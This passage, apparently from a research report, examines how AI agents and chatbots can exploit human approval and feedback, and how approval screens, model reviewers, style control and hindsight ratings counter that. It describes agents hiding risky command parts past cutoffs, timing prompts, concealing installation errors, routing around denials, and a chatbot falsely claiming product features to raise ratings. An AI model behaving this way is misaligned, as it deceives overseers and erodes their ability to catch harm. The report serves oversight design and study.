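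| Thumbs-up training | Simulated users | Liking agreement; not seeing the booking tool | Belief-related |
| Trivia teams | Real students | Trust based on past accuracy | Belief-related |
| Sales, elections and social media | Simulated audience, with one check on real people | False claims, but mostly unknown | Belief-related where known |
| Advertisement text | Real users | Unknown | Unclear |
| Heart reactions | Real users | Habit of closing a chat warmly | Learning-related |
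| GPT-4o update | Real users | Liking agreement | Belief-related |

Only one of these eleven cases is perceptual and one is motor. The motor case comes from an adversary that researchers built to cause mistakes. The perceptual case, the robot hand from 2017, is therefore the only example here of a system that was trained for an ordinary purpose and found a perceptual or motor quirk by itself.

This may mean that such quirks are hard to find or that exploiting them earns little reward. But most of the systems could only write text, answer questions or choose payouts, so they had little chance to exploit perception or movement. The robot controlled what appeared in a picture, the key-press adversary controlled when each shape appeared, and both used that control to exploit a quirk. Two cases are too few to generalize from, especially since researchers are more likely to report a striking success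 than a system that found nothing.

The studies of text also looked mainly for false or harmful content, so a model that had learned to place a weak point where readers tend to skim would have passed most of their checks.

Searching the text for known tricks wouldn't solve this, because a count of techniques can include many that have no effect and leaves out any that are missing from the list. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers prompted a model to change people's minds, sometimes explicitly telling it to manipulate them, but did not train it to do so. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

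## Approval screens that are harder to exploit

The designer of an approval screen can take away much of an AI agent's control over what the overseer sees and when. The designer can also slow down hasty clicks, save the overseer's attention for requests that matter, and bring in other reviewers. These measures all take time or money, and researchers have tested only some of them on people who supervise agents.

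### Who draws the screen

Approval is safer when software that the agent can't modify intercepts each request and displays what will actually run, always in the same layout, so that the screen doesn't rely on the agent's own description. Claude Code partly works this way. The program draws the prompt, but the agent writes the short description that appears with the command.

Showing the exact command isn't always enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and to contact the auditor, and nothing in the request is false. A reviewer can spot the problem only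 if she knows where the file's contents came from.

Their system records what the agent does, including which files it used to make other files, and never relies on the agent's own account. When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the screen quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. It then states the consequence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer has to judge whether that breaks the restriction. Her approval covers only the action on the screen, so the software checks again if the details later change.

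Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
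| Also the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may also have helped, but after statistical adjustment the last two versions differed by 7.9 points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

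The best version took 17 seconds longer per decision than the simplest one, which adds about 28 minutes a day for a developer who answers 100 prompts. The volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to read the prompts, but better organisation won't help a developer who has stopped reading them.

The screen's reliability also depends on the record behind it. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 actions that broke the rules. When part of the record was missing, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86.2 to 63.8 percent. A confident but mistaken summary could make reviewers less careful, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice such mistakes.

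Some commands, like the `python3 setup.py` request in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reveal little about what they will do, even when the screen displays them exactly. For these, the software would have to show the script's contents or, better, the files the script would change.

The trusted software should also decide when the prompt appears. If it waits until the developer has stopped typing, the developer can't accidentally answer the prompt with a keystroke meant for a sentence. This may delay the agent by a few seconds, but it prevents the agent from influencing exactly when the developer sees the request.

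### Protecting the click

Browser designers worked on unintended clicks long before AI agents existed. The proposed web standard that adopted the ideas of Huang and colleagues had the browser compare a screenshot of the protected part of the page by itself with a screenshot of what the user saw. If a sensitive button looked different in the two screenshots, something was covering it, and the browser discarded the click. It also discarded clicks on a button that had only just appeared or changed.

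An approval prompt that trusted software draws in its own window easily meets the visibility requirement. But Akhawe and colleagues showed that people click on fully visible buttons without meaning to, so they reviewed the other available defences.

| Safeguard | Their verdict | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal mouse pointer on any page with a sensitive button | Stops false pointers only | Games and video players can't hide the pointer |
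| Grey out everything except the sensitive button | People can get used to it | A "tremendous" loss of usability, and no equivalent on touchscreens |
| Accept a click only after the pointer has rested on the button for a set time | Doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere | The user has to wait and can't do anything else |
| Require the pointer to enter the button, leave it and return | Practice can make the movement automatic | Hard to explain to a new user |
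| Ask for a second click in an unpredictable place | The only strong defence, and it works on touchscreens | An extra step every time, with a button to look for |

The button for the second click has to appear in an unpredictable place, so that people must look at the screen to find it instead of repeating a practised movement to its usual position. Akhawe and colleagues drew these conclusions by reasoning about their five games and did not test the safeguards on people, so it is unknown how much protection the second click gives.

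Few companies had adopted any of these safeguards when Akhawe and colleagues wrote. Firefox was the only browser that consistently used a delay for sensitive dialogs. Chrome required two clicks in one kind of security dialog, and Facebook required a second click on its "Like" button only when it suspected fraud. Akhawe and colleagues think the reason was usability, since each safeguard makes every click more work for honest users. Desktop Chrome had added a short delay by the time of the webcam-permission experiment, but the game still tricked nearly half of the players.

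People press "Like" buttons constantly and an unwanted one does almost no harm, so a second click would annoy many users to prevent very little. An AI agent's request to permanently delete a database is rare, and approving it by mistake would do serious damage. A second confirmation in an unpredictable place is reasonable for a command like that, as long as users don't have to give one for everything else.

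A minimum display time of one second is short enough to use on every prompt, since it adds less than two minutes to a day with 100 prompts. In the earlier worked example, a developer who approves by reflex clicks about 500 milliseconds after a prompt appears, give or take 100. If the screen ignores all answers for the first second, nearly all of these clicks come too early to count, and she has time to notice a danger before she can answer. The delay doesn't help with someone who learns to wait a second and then approves without reading.

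"Approve" and "deny" should take equal effort, so their buttons should be the same size, equally easy to reach and each one step away. The cookie experiments suggest that the number of steps matters far more than colour or order. If the overseer doesn't answer, the software should treat that as a refusal.

Refusing a request can also take more effort afterwards than approving it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another approach when someone denies a request. A refusal may therefore lead to more prompts, while an approval ends the interruption. The software could reduce this difference by applying one refusal to later attempts at the same result, but it would need a way to recognise those attempts.

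Standing permissions, such as "don't ask again" in Claude Code, are an exception, because they should take more effort to grant than a single approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software should not treat them as evidence of what a user will want later. A separate confirmation or an expiry date would reduce the harm from a careless keystroke.

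### Protecting attention

Better screens only help if people read them, so software should ask about fewer actions and choose those actions by how much harm they could do. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside that folder go to an automated reviewer.

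Amazon's Kiro has a similar arrangement. Giri and Raina report that during a one-week trial inside Amazon, permission rules handled about 70 percent of actions, and the automated reviewer passed about 2 percent of the rest to the user. That is one action in 170, compared with about one in six under Kiro's earlier system. The reduction is clearly large, although the two figures come from different groups of users and the one-in-170 figure leaves out any prompts that the rules themselves required.

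Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked about every action. For the second, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

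| | Approve every action | Model filters requests | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who saw only the ten most doubtful actions did no better than people who saw all 18. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result may not hold for a developer who sees hundreds. The experiment does show that removing harmless prompts isn't enough to make people judge the remaining ones well.

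The group with rules did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan can't say why they approved more, and the comparison is imperfect because they saw only the prompts that their own rules produced. She also recruited some of the group later than the others, although the result was similar without the late recruits. People in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a design protects users.

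Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them, with a way to undo them later. This departs from the rule that silence means refusal, so it is safe only where undoing really works, as it does for a file with a backup but not for a sent email. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable, which would help overseers decide which actions to check most carefully.

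Sorting actions by harm can go wrong too. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories based on their descriptions, then simulated rules that forbade one category at a time. The rules let through 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked.

#### Whole plans

A reviewer can also judge the whole job once, before it starts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan can reveal a harmful combination of steps that no single prompt shows, such as copying the invoice rows and then sending the file.

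However, the agent may later depart from the plan it wrote, so the software has to compare each action with the approved plan and ask the reviewer again when they differ. Long plans create another problem, because a reviewer who objects to one step may not want to reject the other twenty. Letting her strike out a single step makes objecting much easier.

#### Warnings that change

In the three-week app-store experiment, warnings that kept changing in appearance held people's attention better than warnings that always looked the same. Approval software can vary the colour, border or symbol while keeping the information in the same order. It can also use a clearly different screen for the most dangerous actions. The agent must not be able to influence which version appears.

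In that experiment, the changes slowed habituation but did not stop it. Unfamiliar screens also take longer to read, which is intended but still a drawback.

#### Planted requests

Software can measure attention directly by occasionally showing a request the overseer should refuse. Anthropic's study with paid testers did this once per person. A company could do it regularly, again changing only the text of the prompt.

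A few tests are enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading. Suppose a reviewer passes if she refuses at least three of five planted dangerous requests. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of dangerous requests would pass 99 percent of the time, and one who catches 13.6 percent would pass 2 percent of the time. Detecting a small decline in attention would take many more tests.

Planted requests might also keep people alert by making refusals less rare. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the software plants one in every 100, the overseer sees about eleven times as many requests she should refuse. Frequent threats may partly explain why players of the approval game did better than Anthropic's testers. It is still unclear whether planted requests would keep developers alert for months. Planted requests also take time, and they test only for dangers somebody has thought of.

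### More human reviewers

If each reviewer catches a dangerous command with probability c, and their mistakes are independent, then n reviewers catch

1 − (1 − c)^n.

At the 13.6 percent rate in Anthropic's study, three people would catch about 36 percent of dangerous commands (1 − 0.864³ = 0.355), and reaching 89 percent would take about 15 people. One reviewer who catches half of them does better than four who catch 13.6 percent each, so better screens would probably help more than extra people.

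Real reviewers wouldn't be fully independent, because they would see the same words on the same screen. Suppose a tenth of dangerous commands look alarming, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of those but only 6.2 percent of the others. Each reviewer still catches 13.6 percent overall. Three reviewers together catch 26 percent, because they mostly catch the same alarming commands.

Extra reviewers also block more legitimate work. If each one independently refuses 3 percent of good requests and any refusal stops the action, three reviewers block about 9 percent of good requests. Reviewing also takes three times as much labour, and each reviewer may check less carefully because she expects the others to be careful.

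Companies can make reviewers more independent by hiding their answers from each other and giving them different information about the same action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between tasks and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. But the person who answers the prompts is usually a developer who wants her agent to finish the job today, so she benefits from approving.

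### A model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a language model. According to Anthropic, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons about the same information more carefully before deciding.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included them along with the other material, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went too far. Removing explanations could also help human reviewers, since a description written by the agent can influence them too.

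| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | The model blocked 89%; the testers refused 13.6% |
| Real sessions flagged by safety systems | Serious unintended harm in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | The model missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it |
| 52 real actions that went too far (earlier version) | The model missed 17% |
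| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents (earlier version) | The model wrongly blocked 0.4% |

The comparison with the paid testers is the strongest evidence, because the model and the people judged the same commands. The model also did equally well early and late in a session, whereas the testers got worse. But the researchers chose clearly dangerous commands, and the 52 real actions are probably harder to judge. With only 52, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

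The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. If people switch to manual approval for risky work, manual sessions would contain more harm no matter how well the reviewers did. The difference between 2.4 and 6.3 percent is consistent with the controlled study, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

Even a low false-alarm rate may produce more false alarms than real catches. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The model would stop eight or nine of them and wrongly block about 40 other actions. These false alarms matter less than they would with a human reviewer, because the agent usually finds another way to continue without interrupting anyone.

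#### What a person adds

In Anthropic's study, keeping a habitual approver alongside the model would have added very little. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the model alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, so the commands it missed seem to have been hard for people too.

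An attentive user, however, knows what she wants. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions happened when the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that it can overwrite the shared history. The model has to guess what she meant, which she could clarify immediately. Anthropic and Amazon therefore return some decisions to people, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

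Replacing people with a model also makes everyone depend on the same reviewer, with the same blind spots in every session, whereas different developers overlook different things. The model doesn't get tired or press the wrong key, but it has other weaknesses, as the biases of AI judges show. An agent trained in an environment where this model approved its actions would get far more practice against the model than it could ever get against a person. Regular tests by outsiders, using attacks the developer hasn't seen, offer some protection against this. After Anthropic's changes, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in Apollo's unseen set.

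People who no longer see routine requests may also understand less about what the agent is doing. When a prompt does appear, they may pay more attention because prompts are rare, or they may lack the background to answer it. To help, Kiro gives the reason for the concern when it returns to the user after repeated blocks. The effect on people's decisions is unknown, because the published tests compare the model with people who were still answering prompts routinely.

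### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee them effectively, including with suitable interface tools. Overseers must also be able to disregard the system's output and stop it safely. An automated reviewer could support this oversight but probably couldn't replace it.

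To counter automation bias, the article requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Awareness alone may do little, since the coding-agent users who knew about security or privacy problems were not more careful than the others. The requirement for suitable interface tools could achieve more if regulators interpret it to cover, for example, how much effort it takes to refuse a request or how many prompts overseers see.

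Article 14 requires more than one reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A general coding agent probably falls outside both groups unless a company uses it for a listed purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the standards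 on high-risk systems. So far they have published one standard, on quality management, so designers still have no official standard for an effective oversight screen.

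## Collecting feedback so that presentation tricks earn nothing

Developers who train a system on people's responses also decide how those responses become reward. If using a trick doesn't raise the reward, training won't teach the system to use it, even if the trick still works on people.

### Taking presentation out of the system's hands

The simplest method is to let software set the presentation without regard to what the system wrote. Suppose an agent offers an overseer two plans and earns more reward if she picks plan A. If listing a plan first adds h to its score, she picks A with probability

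sigmoid(r_A − r_B + h) when A is first, and

sigmoid(r_A − r_B − h) when A is second.

If two plans are equally good and h = 0.5, an agent that wants A chosen and always lists it first will see the overseer pick A 62 percent of the time. If the software randomizes the order instead, the overseer picks A 62 percent of the time when it is listed first and 38 percent when it is listed second, which averages 50 percent. The agent can't influence the order, so training doesn't reinforce any ordering strategy.

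With a random order, the better plan still wins more often, but slightly less often than it would if order had no effect. With a one-point lead, A wins 72.0 percent of the time instead of 73.1 percent.

A fixed presentation also removes the reward for changing it, but a system can fit its content to a layout that never varies. If a prompt always cut off commands after 80 characters, an agent could gain by putting the risky part past the cutoff. Random choices must be independent of the system. Software that put the first answer to arrive at the top would reward fast answers.

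| Feature | Can software set it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Order of two answers or plans | Yes | Shuffle them for each rater |
| Size, colour and position of buttons | Yes | Use one layout for everything |
| Waiting time | Yes | Hold both answers until both are ready |
| Headings, bold type and lists | Mostly | Show every answer as plain text |
| Length | Partly | Set a word limit |
| When requests appear | Partly | Queue them and show them at times the agent can't choose |
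| Order of points within an answer | Rarely | Shuffle items that don't depend on each other, such as files to delete |
| Tone and wording | No | They are part of the content |

Headings and lists often help readers, but a model trained only on ratings of plain text would not learn when to use them. Developers would have to teach formatting separately.

### Subtracting the effect of style

If software can't set a feature, developers can estimate how much the feature affects people's choices and subtract the effect. The best-known example is the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Developers value a high rank enough to tune models for it. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental Llama 4 model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference".

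The correction, called style control, adds a term to the usual formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(b_A − b_B + g(z_A − z_B)),

where b is a system's strength, z is a measured feature of its answer, such as length, and g is the effect of that feature on votes. The analyst fits b and g together and ranks the systems by b alone.

For example, suppose system A beats system B in 54 percent of votes when their answers are equally long, and in 60 percent when A's answer is one unit longer. The first figure gives a difference in strength of ln(54/46) ≈ 0.16. The second gives a total advantage of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, so g is about 0.25. If A's answers are nearly always one unit longer, its win rate is about 60 percent in an uncorrected ranking and 54 percent with style control. By the same formula, A would win only about 48 percent of votes if B's answer were one unit longer.

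LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard at the time, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024) with four features: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, so 20 extra words matter much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the other three coefficients exceeded 0.031.

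| Model | Rank before | Correcting length only | Correcting formatting only | Correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had tied for 6th place ended up between 4th and 18th. The announcement says that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed 6th in the overall ranking and rose only from 4th to 3rd on a subset of hard prompts.

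The effects of separate features are hard to tell apart. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the analysts corrected only for formatting, but 0.031 when they also corrected for length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. A small coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a feature has little effect on people.

#### Changes since 2024

Arena has had to extend the list of features it corrects for. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and the emotional tone of answers after newer models became more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

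Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in May 2026 the company corrected two biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats it had converted into comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena doesn't report the size of either effect. Neither the answer's position nor the model's company was among the original four features, and the second bias depends on the earlier conversation, so measuring the answers alone could not have revealed it.

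Arena doesn't apply style control everywhere. In August 2025 it made the formula without style control the default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently and Arena wanted to study how.

#### What style control misses

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to list. If a model learned to put its weakest point where readers tend to skim, correcting for length and headings would not remove that advantage.

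The correction can also penalise length that improves an answer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. The correction subtracts as much for a useful explanation as for padding. A single value of g also can't suit every question, since the users Miroyan and colleagues studied cared less about length when they asked for a fact.

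LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational, and it planned randomised trials to separate length from quality. In such a trial, people would see the same content at different lengths. The experiment with lawyers showed that this is difficult, because lengthening a document may also improve it.

On a leaderboard, b is a single number for each system, so it can't vary with the length of a particular answer. In training, a reward model scores each answer separately and can learn to base its score partly on length. If developers only add g(z_A − z_B) to its formula, the model's own score may absorb the length effect and leave g close to zero. They also have to stop that score from tracking length, for example by penalising any correlation between the two, which makes it more likely that useful detail goes unrewarded.

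### Rating after the consequences

Another approach is to have people rate an answer only after they know what it led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation and test it on chatbots that advise shoppers.

In their simulated shop, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the specifications of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. If she rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, her rating depends on what she believes she is getting. The chatbot can raise that rating by falsely saying that a television has 8K resolution.

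When feedback is given in hindsight, the customer decides whether to buy, learns whether the product meets her requirement, and only then gives a rating. In the main training runs, a single language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so that even if it is wrong, the chatbot can't have caused the mistake by exaggerating.

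Liang and colleagues scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when $400 would have been enough therefore scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and this score fell.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online.

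| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. But the purchases were imaginary, and each had one clear requirement that the researchers could check.

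The chatbot in this study gained by making false claims. Hindsight should also work against low-level tricks when they cause visible harm. An overseer who approves a deletion by reflex will give it a poor rating once she sees which files are gone. Hindsight helps less when the harm stays hidden, or when a trick only affects which of two equally good answers she picks. The account of what happened also needs protection from distortion, because an agent that writes its own report can make a bad outcome look good.

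Waiting to see the outcome is practical when a test suite shows within minutes whether code works, but a security hole may take months to discover. Developers could simulate such outcomes instead, although Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect.

### A slower second opinion

Developers can also give experts more time and better tools to re-rate a random sample. This costs much less than having experts rate everything, and it can still remove the reward for a trick that fools only the quick raters.

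Suppose experts re-rate 5 percent of answers. For those answers, the reward is

quick rating + (expert rating − quick rating) / 0.05,

and for all the others it is the quick rating. Dividing by 0.05 makes each correction count twenty times, to make up for the nineteen answers in twenty that nobody re-rated. On average, the reward equals the expert rating, so a trick that works only on quick raters earns nothing.

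These large, rare corrections make training noisier. With yes-or-no ratings, if experts approve half the answers and disagree with the other raters on one in ten, developers need about nine times as many answers to get the same precision as when experts rate everything. Experts would still do less than half as much work, because they see only 5 percent of the answers.

The system must not be able to tell which answers the experts will see, or it could behave well on those and use the trick on the rest. This is a realistic concern because Williams and colleagues' models learned to treat different users differently.

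Experts have quirks too. The practising attorneys in *JudgmentBench* appeared to favour longer documents in their own field. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji studied how crowd workers, experts and language models judged deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. An expert who sees the same layout for the same few minutes may repeat the first rater's mistake. The second rating should therefore use a plain layout and allow time to open the sources or run the code.

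### Modelling what raters believe

Developers can also keep a mistaken rating but interpret it differently. If they know a rater didn't see an error, they can treat her approval as approval of what she thought had happened.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a rater sees only a log of its work. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

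To put illustrative numbers on this, let a visible failure be worth −5, a hidden failure −8 (because it is harder to repair) and skipping the program 0. If the rater thinks there is a 20 percent chance that silence means a hidden failure, she values a silent log at

0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.6.

She therefore prefers it to a log with a visible error, so ordinary training rewards the agent for hiding errors. She would prefer the visible error only if she put the chance above 62.5 percent.

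Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If raters assume that silence means the agent did no work, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants, to show that it worked. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that when the same events always produce the same log, any behaviour that is best according to the ratings but not in reality involves at least one of the two.

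Their remedy is to include the rater's beliefs about what happened in the reward model's formula. Her preference for the silent log is then evidence only that the average value of a hidden failure and a skipped program, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, is higher than the value of a visible failure, not that hiding a failure is good.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had added the command that hides errors, so no number of ratings could show which of the two the rater would prefer.

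Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show how developers can use a few well-understood examples to correct misleading ratings. Suppose a rater gives one piece of valid code 3 points because she misses its security hole, and another −1 because she notices the same kind of hole. If developers know what she noticed each time, they can work out that she gives valid code 3 points and subtracts 4 for a hole, and correct the first rating to −1. This works only if raters sometimes notice each kind of problem. If they never notice security holes, their ratings would be the same whether they disliked holes or liked them.

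Knowing what raters noticed is the hard part. Lang and Forré suggest asking a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, but they call this speculative and report no experiments. A rater's state of mind can also change during a session, for example through fatigue. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) argues that a reward model that uses only the current observation can be wrong about people whose hidden beliefs or moods differ.

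For approval prompts, a cruder model may be enough. Software can record how long a command was on screen and whether its dangerous part was visible, then treat a half-second approval as weak evidence. Discarding such approvals would be risky, because an agent could learn to make doubtful requests look routine so that people approve them too quickly to count, just as Composer exploited discarded examples. Sending a sample of quick approvals to a second reviewer avoids this problem.

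### Comparing approval with outcomes

None of these methods catches every trick, so developers also need a test that works without knowing the trick in advance. They can give successive versions of a system the same set of tasks and track two figures: how often people approve its work, and how often an independent check finds that the work succeeded. The warning sign is a growing gap:

gap = change in approval − change in checked success.

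This test would have flagged both Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where approval rose but correctness barely changed, and the shopping chatbot, whose ratings rose as its advice got worse.

By the standard rule for sample size, the check needs about 1,600 checked tasks per version to detect a 5-point change in a success rate near 50 percent. Developers should also compare the figures for separate groups of users, because a trick that works on 2 percent of people hardly changes the average.

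An outcome check is useful only if it doesn't depend on the same judgements as approval. Arena now trains a reward model on its users' votes to score new models early. That saves time, but the reward model would probably share the voters' biases. A separate AI judge may not be a good substitute either, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. It would be better to run the code, check the sources or count the files an agent deleted by mistake.

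Even concrete measures can reward the wrong thing. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses votes along with signals such as file downloads and repeated attempts. One signal measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command. Arena replaced it in October because it gave no credit to agents that made no errors and counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. Developers should also keep the outcome check out of training, or the system may learn to pass the check without doing the work.

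Higher approval without higher accuracy doesn't prove manipulation, because people may reasonably prefer a clearer or friendlier answer. To find the cause, developers can show new raters the same work in a standard layout. If the extra approval disappears, the layout was responsible. Otherwise the cause is in the content, which developers can then check for accuracy.
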